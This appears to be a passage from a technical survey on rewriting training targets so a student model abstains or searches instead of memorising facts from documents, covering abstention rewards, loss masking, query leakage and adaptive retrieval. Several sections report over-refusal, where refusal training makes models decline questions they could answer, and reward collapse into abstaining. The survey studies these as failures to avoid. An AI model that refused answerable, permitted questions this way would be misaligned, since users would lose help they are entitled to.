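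In *KARL* (2026), by contrast, a fixed three-way reward made a model collapse into abstaining. This happened because the training algorithm compares several answers to the same question. When every answer in the group is either wrong or an abstention, abstaining always scores higher, and these groups had the most influence on whether the model learned to abstain. *KARL* adjusts the reward to follow the model's knowledge boundary. A training set of questions about unfamiliar documents would contain many groups with no correct answer, so this failure is a real risk for target rewriting.

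A student trained with one fixed penalty has one fixed level of caution. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow whatever threshold t the prompt gave. They traced much of an earlier attempt's failure to a scaling step, in which the algorithm subtracts a group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. At t = 0.5 the rewards are −1 and 0, which become −1 and +1 after scaling. At t = 0.9 they are −9 and 0, which also become −1 and +1, so the model can't learn that a wrong answer is worse at the higher threshold.

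They dropped the division and gradually shrank the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter model abstained on more questions, from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. The threshold did control the model's behavior, but accuracy at the highest setting was still below the requested 90%.

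The result on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, is more worrying for a closed-book student. Even their 30-billion-parameter model missed its accuracy targets there by an average of 37 percentage points, about the same as a model trained without any reward for abstaining. It made fewer errors because it answered fewer questions, but it seems to have been poor at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. He and colleagues note that errors on such questions often come from missing facts, which give the model less to base its confidence on. Questions about retrieved documents are likely to be of this kind.

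Long answers need a different method, since a biography or a trial summary can't simply become "I don't know". Kang and colleagues trained a separate reward model to judge the facts in long answers, but found that its scores were also guesses when the material was unfamiliar. They then trained a more cautious reward model on the student's own attempts, which were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects. In biographies, the share of true facts was 47% after ordinary fine-tuning, 53% with the standard reward model and 64% with the cautious one.

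### Refusing what the student knows

Refusal training can make a model abstain on questions it could previously answer, even in subjects the training didn't cover. Wei and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model trained with R-Tuning abstained on 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%, although the original model had solved 83.0%. The model trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6%. A developer who rewrites answers about turbines should therefore also test the student on subjects unrelated to the documents.

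Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, call this over-refusal and cite an earlier experiment in which refusal training cut trivia accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57%. They attribute it to two conflicts in the training data. One is that very similar questions can have opposite targets. If the student can give the Kestrel-3's output but not the Kestrel-4's, training teaches it to answer one question and decline another that differs by a single digit, and it may end up declining both.

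Their remedy is to train the student to refuse the questions on which its sampled answers vary most, and to keep answers for the questions it consistently gets right. Including some known facts late in training might also help. Dang and colleagues found that this restored a model's attention to the name in the question, which a student needs to tell the two turbines apart. But they were trying to reduce factual errors, so any effect on over-refusal is a guess.

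Training one kind of refusal can affect another. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that refusals of questions a model can't answer and of requests it shouldn't fulfil share much of the same internal direction. When the researchers taught safety refusals first and "I don't know" second, general ability and factual accuracy fell substantially. The reverse order largely avoided this. Developers who add abstention targets to a finished assistant are usually working in the worse order, because the assistant has already had its safety training.

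### When the student's knowledge changes

The other conflict that Zhu and colleagues describe arises because the student's knowledge changes during training while the refusals stay fixed. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on questions it already answered well, then retested it on multiple-choice questions where it had given the correct option a probability below one half. That probability rose on 69% of these questions. Many of the increases may have been too small to correct a wrong answer, but some questions marked "I don't know" at the start will have become answerable. They use this trial run to find questions on which the student is improving, and leave those out of the refusals.

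Wei and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave extra reward for abstaining on questions the model had failed before training. Adding this bonus to the three-way reward slightly lowered the overall score, and they suspect the list of failed questions had gone out of date. The three-way reward alone needs no such list because it scores the student's current answers.

There is less evidence about what happens after training, for example if a later update teaches the student the Kestrel-4's output. Kang and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging. If the student has learned to refuse questions about unfamiliar things, it should start answering once the turbine becomes familiar. But a student that has seen the same refusal fifty times may have memorized it as the answer to that question. The safest course is to repeat the closed-book test after each major update and write new targets.

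A model can also get knowledge from its prompt. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) sets refusal targets according to what the model can answer with its retrieved passages, not just from memory. A student whose refusal training never includes documents might decline a question even when the trial report is in its prompt.

### What an abstention can leak

The answer "I don't know" can't teach the student that the Kestrel-4 reached 41 megawatts, however often it is repeated, because it doesn't contain the figure. But the question may contain it, as in "Why did the Kestrel-4 stop at 41 megawatts?" Masking the question from the loss removes the direct pressure to learn the number, though a refusal that repeats the question can bring that pressure back. For example, "I don't know which engineer was injured in the Kestrel-4 trials" trains the student on the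 fact that an engineer was injured.

The teacher may also leak information. If it generates the refusal with the report in context, the output might be "I can't confirm whether the turbine passed its 40-megawatt goal," which would put the goal in the student's training target. A fixed phrase is duller but less likely to leak details from the report.

A target with a stated confidence leaks the report's answer more easily than "I don't know" does. Suppose the student guesses 38, 41, 44 and 47 equally often, and the developer follows Yang and colleagues by keeping a correct sample. The target becomes "I'm about 25% confident that it reached 41 megawatts." The student did produce that figure, but the developer chose it over the other three because it matches the report, so training on it teaches the student which guess is correct. Rewarding correct answers has the same effect, since it makes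 41 more likely each time the student guesses it. To avoid this, the developer could use the student's most common answer and set the confidence by how often its samples agree, without consulting the report. But a student that is consistently wrong would then learn to sound sure.

### Abstaining or searching

Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule gives a rough way to compare abstaining with searching. For the student that is 60% sure, with the threshold at 75%, answering has an expected score of −0.6 and abstaining scores 0. If a search would raise its chance of being right to 90%, searching has an expected score of +0.6, minus a deduction for the search's time and money. Abstaining is better only if that deduction is more than 0.6 or the search is unlikely to find the answer.

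Wei and colleagues' Llama model trained with the three-way reward answered 31.0% of questions correctly from memory. A version trained and tested with retrieved passages answered 44.4% correctly and made slightly fewer errors (18.8%, against 20.5%). This gives some idea of how much retrieval helps, but the passages were always supplied, so it doesn't show how well a student would do if it had to decide when to search.

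The student should still abstain when it has no search tool, when the answer is personal or dangerous, or when the user doesn't want the question sent to an outside search service. Even a student with a good search tool needs some abstention targets, because a search for the Kestrel-5 will find nothing, and the student should then say so instead of guessing 38 megawatts.

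## How is an answer replaced by a search call, and which parts are trained?

The developer replaces the Kestrel-4 answer with a short trajectory that includes the search step missing from the original training pair. The student decides to search, writes a query and answers from the returned passage. The passage comes from the search system, not the student, so the developer has to choose which tokens count towards the loss.

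### Building the trajectory

Each trajectory starts with only the question. A model writes a sentence of reasoning, such as "I don't have a reliable figure for this turbine, so I'll look it up," and then the query "Kestrel-4 trial output". The developer's software runs the query and adds the best passage to the trajectory, and the model writes an answer with that passage in its context. When someone uses the finished student, software likewise pauses it at the end of a query, runs the search and lets it continue with the result in its context.

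Give each token y_t a mask value m_t, which is 1 if the student trains on the token and 0 if it only reads it. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*Traverse* (Ma, Aster et al., 2026) trains a web-search agent with a loss of this form and sets one mask value for each turn. The mask is always 0 for instructions, user messages, tool output and the teacher's bad turns, such as clearing its working memory too early. The student can still read the bad turns, so it learns how the teacher recovered from a mistake without learning to make it.

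*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, recommends converting each saved trajectory into the student's own format and labelling every token by its origin. Otherwise the mask can end up on the wrong text.

### Where the training text stops

The developer can end the trajectory after the query, after the passage, or after the answer. The table gives the mask value of each part under these three designs.

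| Part | Text | Stop at the query | Masked result, no answer | Masked result, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What output did the Kestrel-4 turbine reach in trials? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision | I don't have a reliable figure for this turbine, so I'll look it up. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Query | Kestrel-4 trial output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passage | In trials the Kestrel-4 reached 41 megawatts. | Absent | 0 | 0 |
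| Answer | The Kestrel-4 turbine reached 41 megawatts in trials. | Absent | Absent | 1 |

Ending the training example at the query keeps the figure out of the training text altogether. The developer doesn't have to run the search, though it makes sense to check that the query would find the report. But the student gets no practice in using results. A model that already answers well from passages may not need any, but a student that has also trained on many abstentions might say "I don't know" even when the report is in its context.

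For a question that takes one search, adding a masked passage after the search call doesn't change training, because the passage contributes nothing to the loss and no trained token follows it. The passage does affect training when a second query follows. Suppose the question is what output the Kestrel-3's replacement reached. The first search returns a page that names the Kestrel-4, and the second query is "Kestrel-4 trial output". The student can write that query only by reading the first result, so the training example has to include that result, but the developer can still leave out the final answer.

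The usual choice is to train on the answer as well, which puts "41" back among the trained tokens, but now the student can copy it from the passage. If the student gives "41" a probability of 0.95, that token adds 0.05 to the loss, compared with 6.9 in the original pair. The gradient on its logit, which is proportional to 1 − p, falls from 0.999 to 0.05. A closed-book test is needed to measure how much of the figure the student still stores, because the loss alone can't show this.

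This design also lets the developer include failed searches. A trajectory for the Kestrel-5 can contain a query, irrelevant passages and then "I couldn't find a figure for the Kestrel-5."

Some systems train on much more document text than a one-line answer contains. *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the model copy the relevant evidence word for word before it answers. It masks the passages but not the copied evidence, so that the model learns to select and use that evidence. For a report that names an injured engineer, a short answer seems safer.

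No published experiment seems to compare all three designs on the same data. Stopping at the query is the cautious option when the documents are sensitive and the student already reads retrieved documents well. Training on the answer suits a student that still reads them poorly.

### Leaving out the mask

If the developer forgets to mask the passage, the student has to predict it from only the question and the query. The first "41" is now in the passage, with nothing earlier to copy it from, so it adds 6.9 to the loss again. Every other fact in the passage adds to the loss for the same reason, including facts the original answer never mentioned. A missing mask can therefore make a rewritten target worse than the answer it replaced. *What Broke & Why* warns that training on tool output teaches a model to hallucinate it, so the student might also invent a search result instead of waiting for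 a real one.

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) did train a model on tool results. Earlier projects had taught models to write search queries, often with a lot of human supervision. Schick and colleagues instead gave GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, a handful of examples and had it insert tool calls into ordinary web text. The five tools included a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine and a calculator. The researchers ran the calls, kept those whose results made the next few words easier to predict, and fine-tuned GPT-J with the standard loss on the text including these calls and their results.

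Schick and colleagues also tested the model with its tools switched off. On three sets of statements with a missing fact, it scored 22.1, 6.3 and 34.9, while a control model trained on the same text without calls scored 19.2, 5.6 and 33.2. The difference could come from facts in the unmasked results, but nobody checked whether those results contained the tested facts. The model also beat the control on arithmetic with its calculator switched off (14.8 against 9.6 on one test), which they attribute to practice on many worked calls.

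*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) argues against routine masking. It compares training on actions alone with training on actions and tool output, using 50,000 trajectories of agents working at a computer's command line. Tool output makes up about 45% of the text. A command's output depends partly on the command, so a model that learns to predict it may learn something general about how computers behave. By contrast, nothing in the query "Kestrel-4 trial output" implies the figure 41, so a student that learned to predict the search result would mostly be learning the report's contents.

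### Tests of masking in reinforcement learning

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) both trained models with and without the mask, using reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct final answer. *Search-R1* connected the student to a search engine over Wikipedia. *ZEROSEARCH* avoided the cost of real searches by using another language model to simulate the search engine during training, then tested the student with Google. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question sets.

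| Experiment | Student | Results masked | Results not masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1 | 34.3 |
| Search-R1 | Qwen2.5-3B | 30.3 | 26.2 |
| ZeroSearch | Llama-3.2-3B | 36.07 | 34.53 |

Masking raised the average score in every comparison, by 1.5 to 8.8 points, but it didn't help on every question set. The smaller Search-R1 student did slightly better without the mask on two of the seven sets, and the ZeroSearch student scored the same with or without it on two. Both papers also report that training was more stable with the mask.

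These experiments measure accuracy and stability, but not how much the students memorized. The students could search during every test, so one that had memorized hundreds of passages might still have scored lower than one that had memorized none. The results are a reason to mask, but they aren't evidence that masking keeps facts out of the weights.

The difference in training methods also limits the comparison. In reinforcement learning, an unmasked passage becomes more likely after a good answer and less likely after a bad one. In fine-tuning on saved trajectories, every unmasked token becomes more likely each time the student trains on it. Forgetting the mask should therefore cause more memorization in fine-tuning, although neither group tested this.

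### Agent Distillation

*Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest test of search trajectories as fine-tuning targets. In its method, called Agent Distillation, the teacher, Qwen2.5-32B, repeatedly writes a thought, writes a short program that can search Wikipedia or do a calculation, and reads the output. The students are four smaller Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

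The teacher attempted 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which need facts from two articles, and 2,000 competition problems from MATH. The researchers kept one trajectory per question if its final answer was correct, which left about 2,000. The students trained on these for two epochs. The loss covered thoughts and programs, including the program that submits the final answer, but no tool output. This is the third design in the table above.

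One comparison group of students learned from the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, written without tools. A second group learned from the same kind of reasoning but also received retrieved passages in both training and testing. The next table gives average scores on eight tests, four of factual questions and four of mathematics.

| Student size | Plain reasoning | Plain reasoning with retrieval | Agent Distillation | Agent Distillation with two additions |
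|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 13.6 | 15.9 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 21.2 | 24.6 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| 3 billion | 27.7 | 28.5 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| 7 billion | 33.5 | 32.1 | 39.9 | 42.6 |

The main finding is that an agent student matches a plain-reasoning student of the next size up. With the basic method alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter agent scores 28.0 against the larger student's 27.7, and the 3-billion-parameter agent scores 33.6 against 33.5. The smallest agent passes the next size's 21.2 only with the two additions, which raise its score from 19.2 to 21.9. The 7-billion-parameter agent has no larger student to compare with, but its 39.9 is close to the 39.5 that the 32-billion-parameter teacher scores when reasoning without tools.

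One addition changes how the teacher begins its trajectories. The other has the student sample eight actions at each step and choose the one whose output is most common, so part of the gain in the last column comes from extra computation at test time.

The agents also had tools that the plain-reasoning students lacked, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of training. Results for untrained models with the same tools help to estimate that effect. These results are averages over the four factual tests, calculated from the individual scores.

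| Student size | Trained on plain reasoning | Trained on plain reasoning with retrieval | Agent without training | Agent after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.2 | 17.5 | 1.5 | 22.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 16.5 | 23.8 | 7.8 | 28.7 |
| 3 billion | 23.2 | 26.4 | 26.5 | 34.1 |
| 7 billion | 27.9 | 29.3 | 37.7 | 42.0 |

The smallest models could hardly use the tools before training, so almost all of their performance as agents came from training on the trajectories. The 7-billion-parameter model already scored well above either plain-reasoning student when it was given the tools without this training, and the trajectories added another 4.3 points. Search-call targets will therefore probably improve a large, capable student's accuracy less than the headline comparison suggests.

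Kang, Jeong and colleagues describe their method as teaching agents "without memorizing factual knowledge and calculations". That is their motivation, but they don't test it. They score the student agents only with working tools, and never test them closed-book on facts from the training passages. Such a test might have found little memorization anyway, because Gekhman and colleagues' model had learned few unknown facts even after several passes over its training data, and these students were trained for only two.

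The study also lacks the comparison that matters most for target rewriting, which is a student trained on answers from documents it couldn't see. The plain-reasoning students learned from facts the teacher remembered, and the students with retrieval were given passages. The study is good evidence that small models can learn to search from about 2,000 examples, but it doesn't show whether those examples reduce knowledge absorption.

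### When the query gives away the answer

Masking the passage doesn't help if the figure appears earlier in the trajectory. A teacher given the report in advance may write the figure into the query or the reasoning before it.

| Version | Reasoning before the search | Query |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the figure | The Kestrel-4 reached 41 megawatts, but I should confirm that. | Kestrel-4 41 megawatts trial report |
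| Leaks other details | The coastal trials in March should have the figure. | Kestrel-4 output coastal trials March |
| Clean | I don't have a reliable figure for this turbine. | Kestrel-4 trial output |

The student has to learn to write queries, so the developer can't just mask them. In the first version, "41" comes before any passage the student could copy it from, as in the original pair. The student may also learn to put a guessed answer in its queries. Asked about the Kestrel-5, it could search for "Kestrel-5 38 megawatts" and find a page about the Kestrel-3, which did reach 38. The problem with the second version is easier to miss because the answer isn't in it, but the place and month still come from the report.

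There is little evidence about how often this happens. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) measured a similar kind of leak in teachers' feedback on a student's attempts. A judging model found leaks in no more than 5% of the replies, and the rate was lowest when the teacher had seen neither the answer nor the solution. Even a 5% rate would put 500 leaking examples in a set of 10,000, though the rate for search queries could be quite different.

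### Writing queries from the question alone

The simplest remedy is to hide the report from the model that writes the query. The developer gives that model the question and the standing instructions, runs its query, and only then checks whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. The checker can be given the answer because none of its output goes into the target. If the search fails, the developer asks for another query, still from the question alone. After a few failures, an abstention is a better target.

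A little information still gets through, because the developer knows which query worked. Choosing one query out of five conveys at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. This is harmless when the queries differ only in wording. But if the model puts guesses in its queries, trying 38, 41, 44 and 47 in turn, then keeping the query that finds the report reveals the figure. The developer can prevent this by rejecting any query that contains a number or name not in the question.

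That rule is too strict when there are several searches, because later queries have to use what earlier ones found. One of Sun and colleagues' examples asks where the father of the singer Clara Novello was born. The student first searches for "place of birth of Clara Novello's father". The results suggest that he was Vincent Novello, so the student then searches for "place of birth of Vincent Novello". His name would have been a leak in the first query, but the student can use it in the second because it appeared in the results. A workable rule is to allow a fact in the student's text only if it is in the question or in a result the student has already received.

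On some hard questions, a model that doesn't know the answer seldom finds the right pages. *GrepSeek* (Salemi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the work between a student and a "Tutor" that knows the answer. The student searches 21 million Wikipedia passages with text-matching commands. The Tutor works backwards, looking first for a passage that supports the answer and then for one that leads to that passage. Its commands must not contain the answer it is searching for or any other name for that answer.

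The steps are then put in forward order. A "Planner" that hasn't seen the answer drafts the reasoning for each step, using only what the student would know by then. The Tutor then edits the draft so that it leads to the command that worked. This edit could reintroduce the answer, so a final check discards any trajectory that mentions a fact before a search has found it. Salemi and colleagues include this check because they expect subtle leaks despite the ban on answer words.

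This process produced 10,000 trajectories. A 9-billion-parameter student fine-tuned on them and then trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.52 on average. With reinforcement learning alone, training was unstable and the average score was 0.32. This comparison removed the whole fine-tuning stage, not just the leak checks, so it doesn't show how much damage leaking trajectories would have done.

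Other pipelines use privileged information but keep it out of the queries. *OpenResearcher* (2026) searches the web for each question together with its answer, but only once, before generating any trajectories, to make sure that its document collection contains the evidence. *Inspire* (2026) shows its teacher the titles and shortened abstracts of the papers the teacher should find. It then replays each trajectory with the ordinary prompt and scans it for text copied from this private material and for queries that identify a particular paper.

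Toolformer's filter also catches some leaks, although Schick and colleagues designed it to find useful calls. Their model wrote its queries with the complete text in view, including the words the tool was supposed to supply. They kept a call only if

$$\min\big(L(\text{no call}),\, L(\text{query only})\big) - L(\text{query and result}) \ge \tau$$

where L is a weighted loss on the next few words and τ is a threshold. The first word after the call has a weight of one third. Suppose that word is "41", and its probability is 0.001 after a clean query alone and 0.95 once the result is there too. The difference is about 2.3, enough to pass a threshold of 1. If the query already contains the figure and raises the probability to 0.5 by itself, the result adds only about 0.2 and the filter rejects the call. It would miss a leak of the trial's month or location, which does little to help predict "41".

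### What the teacher already remembers

A teacher that can't see the report can still use what it learned in its own training. Asked who patented a gas turbine in 1791, a large teacher may write "John Barber's patent" in its first query, before it has read anything. *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows* (2026) therefore leaves out questions about people and things the teacher is familiar with, which made the teachers search more. With equal numbers of trajectories, students trained on the filtered sets scored 6 to 8 points higher, depending on the teacher. Those scores measure accuracy with search, so they don't show whether the students memorized fewer facts.

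Kang, Jeong and colleagues ran into the same problem. In the first of their two additions, the teacher writes a sentence of ordinary reasoning before using its tools. This helped on hard mathematics problems but led students to search less on factual questions. On a question that depended on who founded geometry, a student trained with the addition wrote that it was Euclid without searching, while a student trained without it looked the founder up. A teacher can therefore train students to answer from memory even when its trajectories contain searches.

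If a leaking sentence appears in an otherwise good trajectory, the developer can mask it or rewrite it. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) tries both on sentences that depend on instructions only the teacher had. Masking needs no further model calls, and it worked better than giving those sentences less weight. But a masked sentence stays in the student's context. If "The Kestrel-4 reached 41 megawatts" comes before the query, the student practises searching with the answer already in its context, but the answer won't be there when a user asks. Masking a leaking query would also remove the search it was meant to teach, so for search-call targets the developer usually has to rewrite the leak or generate the trajectory again.

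## How does the student learn when a search is needed?

A student that can write good queries still has to decide which questions need a search. It should look up the Kestrel-4's output but not the number of watts in a megawatt. Researchers first taught this decision with labels in the training text and later with rewards for the student's own choices.

### When a search is worth its cost

Let p₀ be the student's chance of answering correctly from memory, p_s its chance after a search, and c the cost of searching, measured in correct answers. A search is worthwhile when

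$$p_s - p_0 > c$$

Suppose the student would be right 55% of the time from memory and 85% of the time with a search, and the penalty for searching is 0.10. The gain is 0.30, so it should search. Across 100 such questions, searching produces 30 more correct answers, and the penalties add up to the value of 10. If the student were right 80% of the time from memory, the gain would be only 0.05 and it should answer directly. With 85% accuracy after a search, the student breaks even when it is right 75% of the time from memory.

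A penalty for wrong answers makes searching more attractive. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule at a threshold of 75%, the break-even point rises to 82.5%.

Over-search means searching when the rule favours answering. For example, the student may look up something it already knows or keep searching after it has found the answer. Under-search means answering when the rule favours searching. For target rewriting, under-search is usually worse because it leads to invented figures.

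### Self-RAG

*SELF-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained Llama 2 models to decide when a search is needed as they write. It added special "reflection tokens" to the models' vocabulary, and the models learned to predict them like any other token.

| Token | What the model judges | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Would retrieved text help with what comes next? | Yes, no, or continue with the earlier passage |
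| Relevant | Does this passage help with the question? | Relevant or irrelevant |
| Supported | Does the passage back up the sentence just written? | Fully, partially or not at all |
| Useful | Is the whole response helpful? | 1 to 5 |

GPT-4 labeled roughly 4,000 to 19,000 examples for each type of token. Asai and colleagues trained a second model, the critic, on these labels to avoid paying for GPT-4 to label everything. On held-out examples, the critic's labels matched GPT-4's about 94% of the time on whether to retrieve and on support, 80% on relevance and 74% on usefulness.

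The critic then annotated about 146,000 existing instruction-response pairs. For each pair, it predicted whether retrieval would help. If so, a search system retrieved passages using both the instruction and the full response as its query. The critic went through the response sentence by sentence, and where it predicted that a passage was needed, the developers inserted one that was relevant and at least partly supported the sentence. If no passage qualified, they inserted one at random. They masked the passages from the loss when training the final model, the generator, and did not use the critic again.

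The marked-up target for the Kestrel-4 would contain a request to retrieve, the trial report, a "relevant" token, the sentence giving the 41-megawatt figure, a "fully supported" token and a usefulness score.

When someone uses the finished model, its probabilities for "yes" and "no" determine whether it searches. It retrieves when

$$\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})} > \delta$$

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.5. The share of "yes" in their combined probability is 0.375, so the model searches at a threshold of 0.2, the default for most of the tests, but not at 0.5. A developer can change how often the model searches by adjusting the threshold, without retraining the model. When Asai and colleagues raised the threshold, accuracy fell slightly on claims about public health and more on PopQA, a question set with many questions about obscure people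 and things.

After a search, the model writes a separate continuation for each passage and scores it by adding the continuation's probability to weighted scores for relevance, support and usefulness. The support score is the probability of "fully supported" plus half the probability of "partially supported". Suppose those probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05 for the continuation based on the trial report, and 0.05 and 0.10 for the one based on a report on a pump. The support scores are then 0.925 and 0.10, which gives the first continuation a large advantage.

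The 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG model answered 54.9% of the PopQA questions correctly. A model trained on the same instructions and responses, but without passages or reflection tokens, answered 48.7% correctly when it received passages at test time. On a test of long answers with citations, 66.9% of Self-RAG's citations supported their claims, compared with 5.0% of the other model's.

Asai and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using a smaller training set of 50,000 examples. One variant trained without passages, and another always had the top passage but no reflection tokens. Both did much worse than the full method. At test time, using only the top passage caused a large drop on PopQA and on the citation test, and ignoring the support score also hurt the cited answers. These results show that choosing among passages matters a great deal. They are weaker evidence about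 the decision to search, because the variant without reflection tokens lost several abilities at once.

### What Self-RAG offers target rewriting

Self-RAG shows that a developer can automatically add search decisions to existing answers and train a model to make those decisions with ordinary fine-tuning. But Asai and colleagues designed it to improve accuracy and citations, and two of its design choices conflict with the goal of keeping facts out of the weights.

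The first is the source of the search label. GPT-4 judged whether outside documents would improve the response, without checking what the student knew. For target rewriting, the label should come from a closed-book test of the student.

The second is that the original response stays in the target even if the search fails. If the search system returns only the pump report, the student trains on an "irrelevant" token followed by "The Kestrel-4 reached 41 megawatts." The token serves as a warning to the reader, but the student still trains on the figure, as it does with the hedged answer. A developer would need to replace that sentence with an abstention.

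Self-RAG appears to rely less on memory than three other models when it has retrieved passages. Asai and colleagues checked whether each model's correct answers appeared in those passages. Only 2% of Self-RAG's correct answers were missing from them, compared with 15% to 20% for the other models. This shows that Self-RAG mostly answered from its passages when it had them, but not which facts it could have produced without them.

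### Learning from the student's own mistakes

In *When to Retrieve*, Labruna, Campos and Azkune (2024) based the search label on the student's own knowledge. Their method, Adapt-LLM, asks a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model each training question once, without documents. If the answer is correct, the reference answer becomes the target. If it is wrong, the question produces two training examples. In one, the target is a single token that requests retrieval. In the other, the prompt includes a passage and the target is the reference answer.

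This is close to target rewriting. For the Kestrel-4, one example would teach the student to ask for help, and the other would teach it to read 41 from the report. The student would never be trained to give the figure without seeing the report. However, a student guessing among four figures would pass this single-attempt test a quarter of the time, and the developer would then keep "41" as a closed-book target.

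Labruna and colleagues trained one version of the student on questions from Google searches and another on SQuAD, and tested both on PopQA. The table divides the test questions by whether the student asked for retrieval. For each group, the accuracy for the option the student didn't choose comes from a separate model trained either always or never to use passages.

| Training questions | Student's choice | Share of test questions | Correct from memory | Correct with a passage |
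|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | Retrieve | 82.3% | 14.7% | 33.0% |
| Google searches | Answer directly | 17.7% | 62.4% | 55.7% |
| SQuAD | Retrieve | 83.9% | 9.9% | 33.4% |
| SQuAD | Answer directly | 16.1% | 62.9% | 57.7% |

With a search penalty of 0.10, the student's choices were right on average. Retrieval raised accuracy by 18 to 24 points on the questions where the student asked for it, and would have lowered it by 5 to 7 points on the others. Overall accuracy was 36.8% and 38.2% for the two versions, slightly better than always retrieving (35.9% and 36.6%). The main benefit was avoiding about one search in six.

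Some models also search selectively before any such training. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026) told an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that it could search for mathematical material while solving problems. It searched on 14% of the easiest problems in one test and 60% of the hardest. When it chose not to search, it was right 63.7% of the time, compared with 44.2% for the same model working through all the problems without a search tool. Much of that difference may arise because the problems it chose not to search on were easier, so the result is better evidence that the model recognized difficulty than that the option to search improved its reasoning.

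Fine-tuning can also leave a student searching too little. When Song and colleagues trained R1-Searcher++ only on saved examples, without the later reinforcement learning, it made about one search per question on two test sets whose questions require several facts. It answered 45.6% of the questions correctly on one set and 19.4% on the other, 13 to 14 percentage points less than after the full training. They attribute the poor results mainly to the model relying too much on memory. A developer who uses search-call targets should therefore check whether the student searches enough on new questions, even if it reproduces its training examples well.

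### Comparing attempts with and without search

When reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, the student tends to learn to search by default, because a needless search isn't penalized and occasionally helps. *AdaSearch* (2025) retested a published 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model and found that it searched on every question, including those it could have answered from memory.

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same habit developed during training. By step 50, the student searched in almost every attempt, and eventually close to 50% of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. When a fixed penalty was added for every search, the student stopped making searches it needed, accuracy fell below that of training without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250.

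The SAAS method bases the penalty on what the student can currently do. For each question, the student makes one group of attempts with search disabled and another with it enabled. The results determine how searching affects the reward.

| Results for the question | Label | Penalty on a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least two correct attempts without search | No search needed | A fixed amount for every search |
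| None correct without search, at least one correct with it | Search needed | A fixed amount for each search beyond the fewest that produced a correct answer |
| Anything else | Undetermined | None |

Suppose the student never gives the Kestrel-4's output without searching, but one attempt succeeds after a single search. An attempt that succeeds after three searches is then penalized for each of its two extra searches, while the attempt with one search receives no penalty. Wrong answers receive no search penalty, so the student can't improve the score of a bad answer by searching less. The student first learns to answer well without a search penalty, which is added only when its accuracy stops improving.

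Tang and colleagues compared SAAS with Search-R1 and with HiPRAG, which rewards individual search steps. The table gives averages over seven question sets for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Correct answers | Searches per question | Searched when memory was enough | Redundant searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% | 18.9% |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 | 100.0% | 19.5% |
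| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% | 6.3% |

SAAS made fewer than half as many searches as HiPRAG, and its accuracy was about one point lower. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it had the highest accuracy (45.8%) and the fewest searches (1.13). But even the larger SAAS student searched on nearly half of the questions it could have answered from memory.

Applying the penalty from the start instead of later lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%. When the researchers labelled the questions only once, before training, accuracy was 42.8%. Changing the required number of correct attempts from two to one, three or four also lowered accuracy, to about 43%.

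Lucky guesses can also distort this test's results. In a group of eight attempts, a student guessing among four figures has a 63% chance of being right at least twice, and the reward would then penalize it for looking up a figure it can only guess.

### Comparing belief with action

SAAS uses the student's results to judge whether a search is needed. *MetaRAG* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead asks the student directly, using a separate prompt at each step of a training attempt, whether it can answer the question confidently given what it has read so far. The belief score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", after the two are scaled to add up to 1.

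Before reading anything about the Kestrel-4, the student might assign 0.2 to "yes" and 0.8 to "no", for a score of −0.6. Searching is consistent with that score, so MetaRAG counts answering at this step as under-search. After the student reads the report, its score might rise to 0.8. Answering is then consistent with the score, and MetaRAG counts another search as over-search.

The reward for an attempt is

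$$R = R_{\text{correct}} \times (1 + \lambda R_{\text{match}})$$

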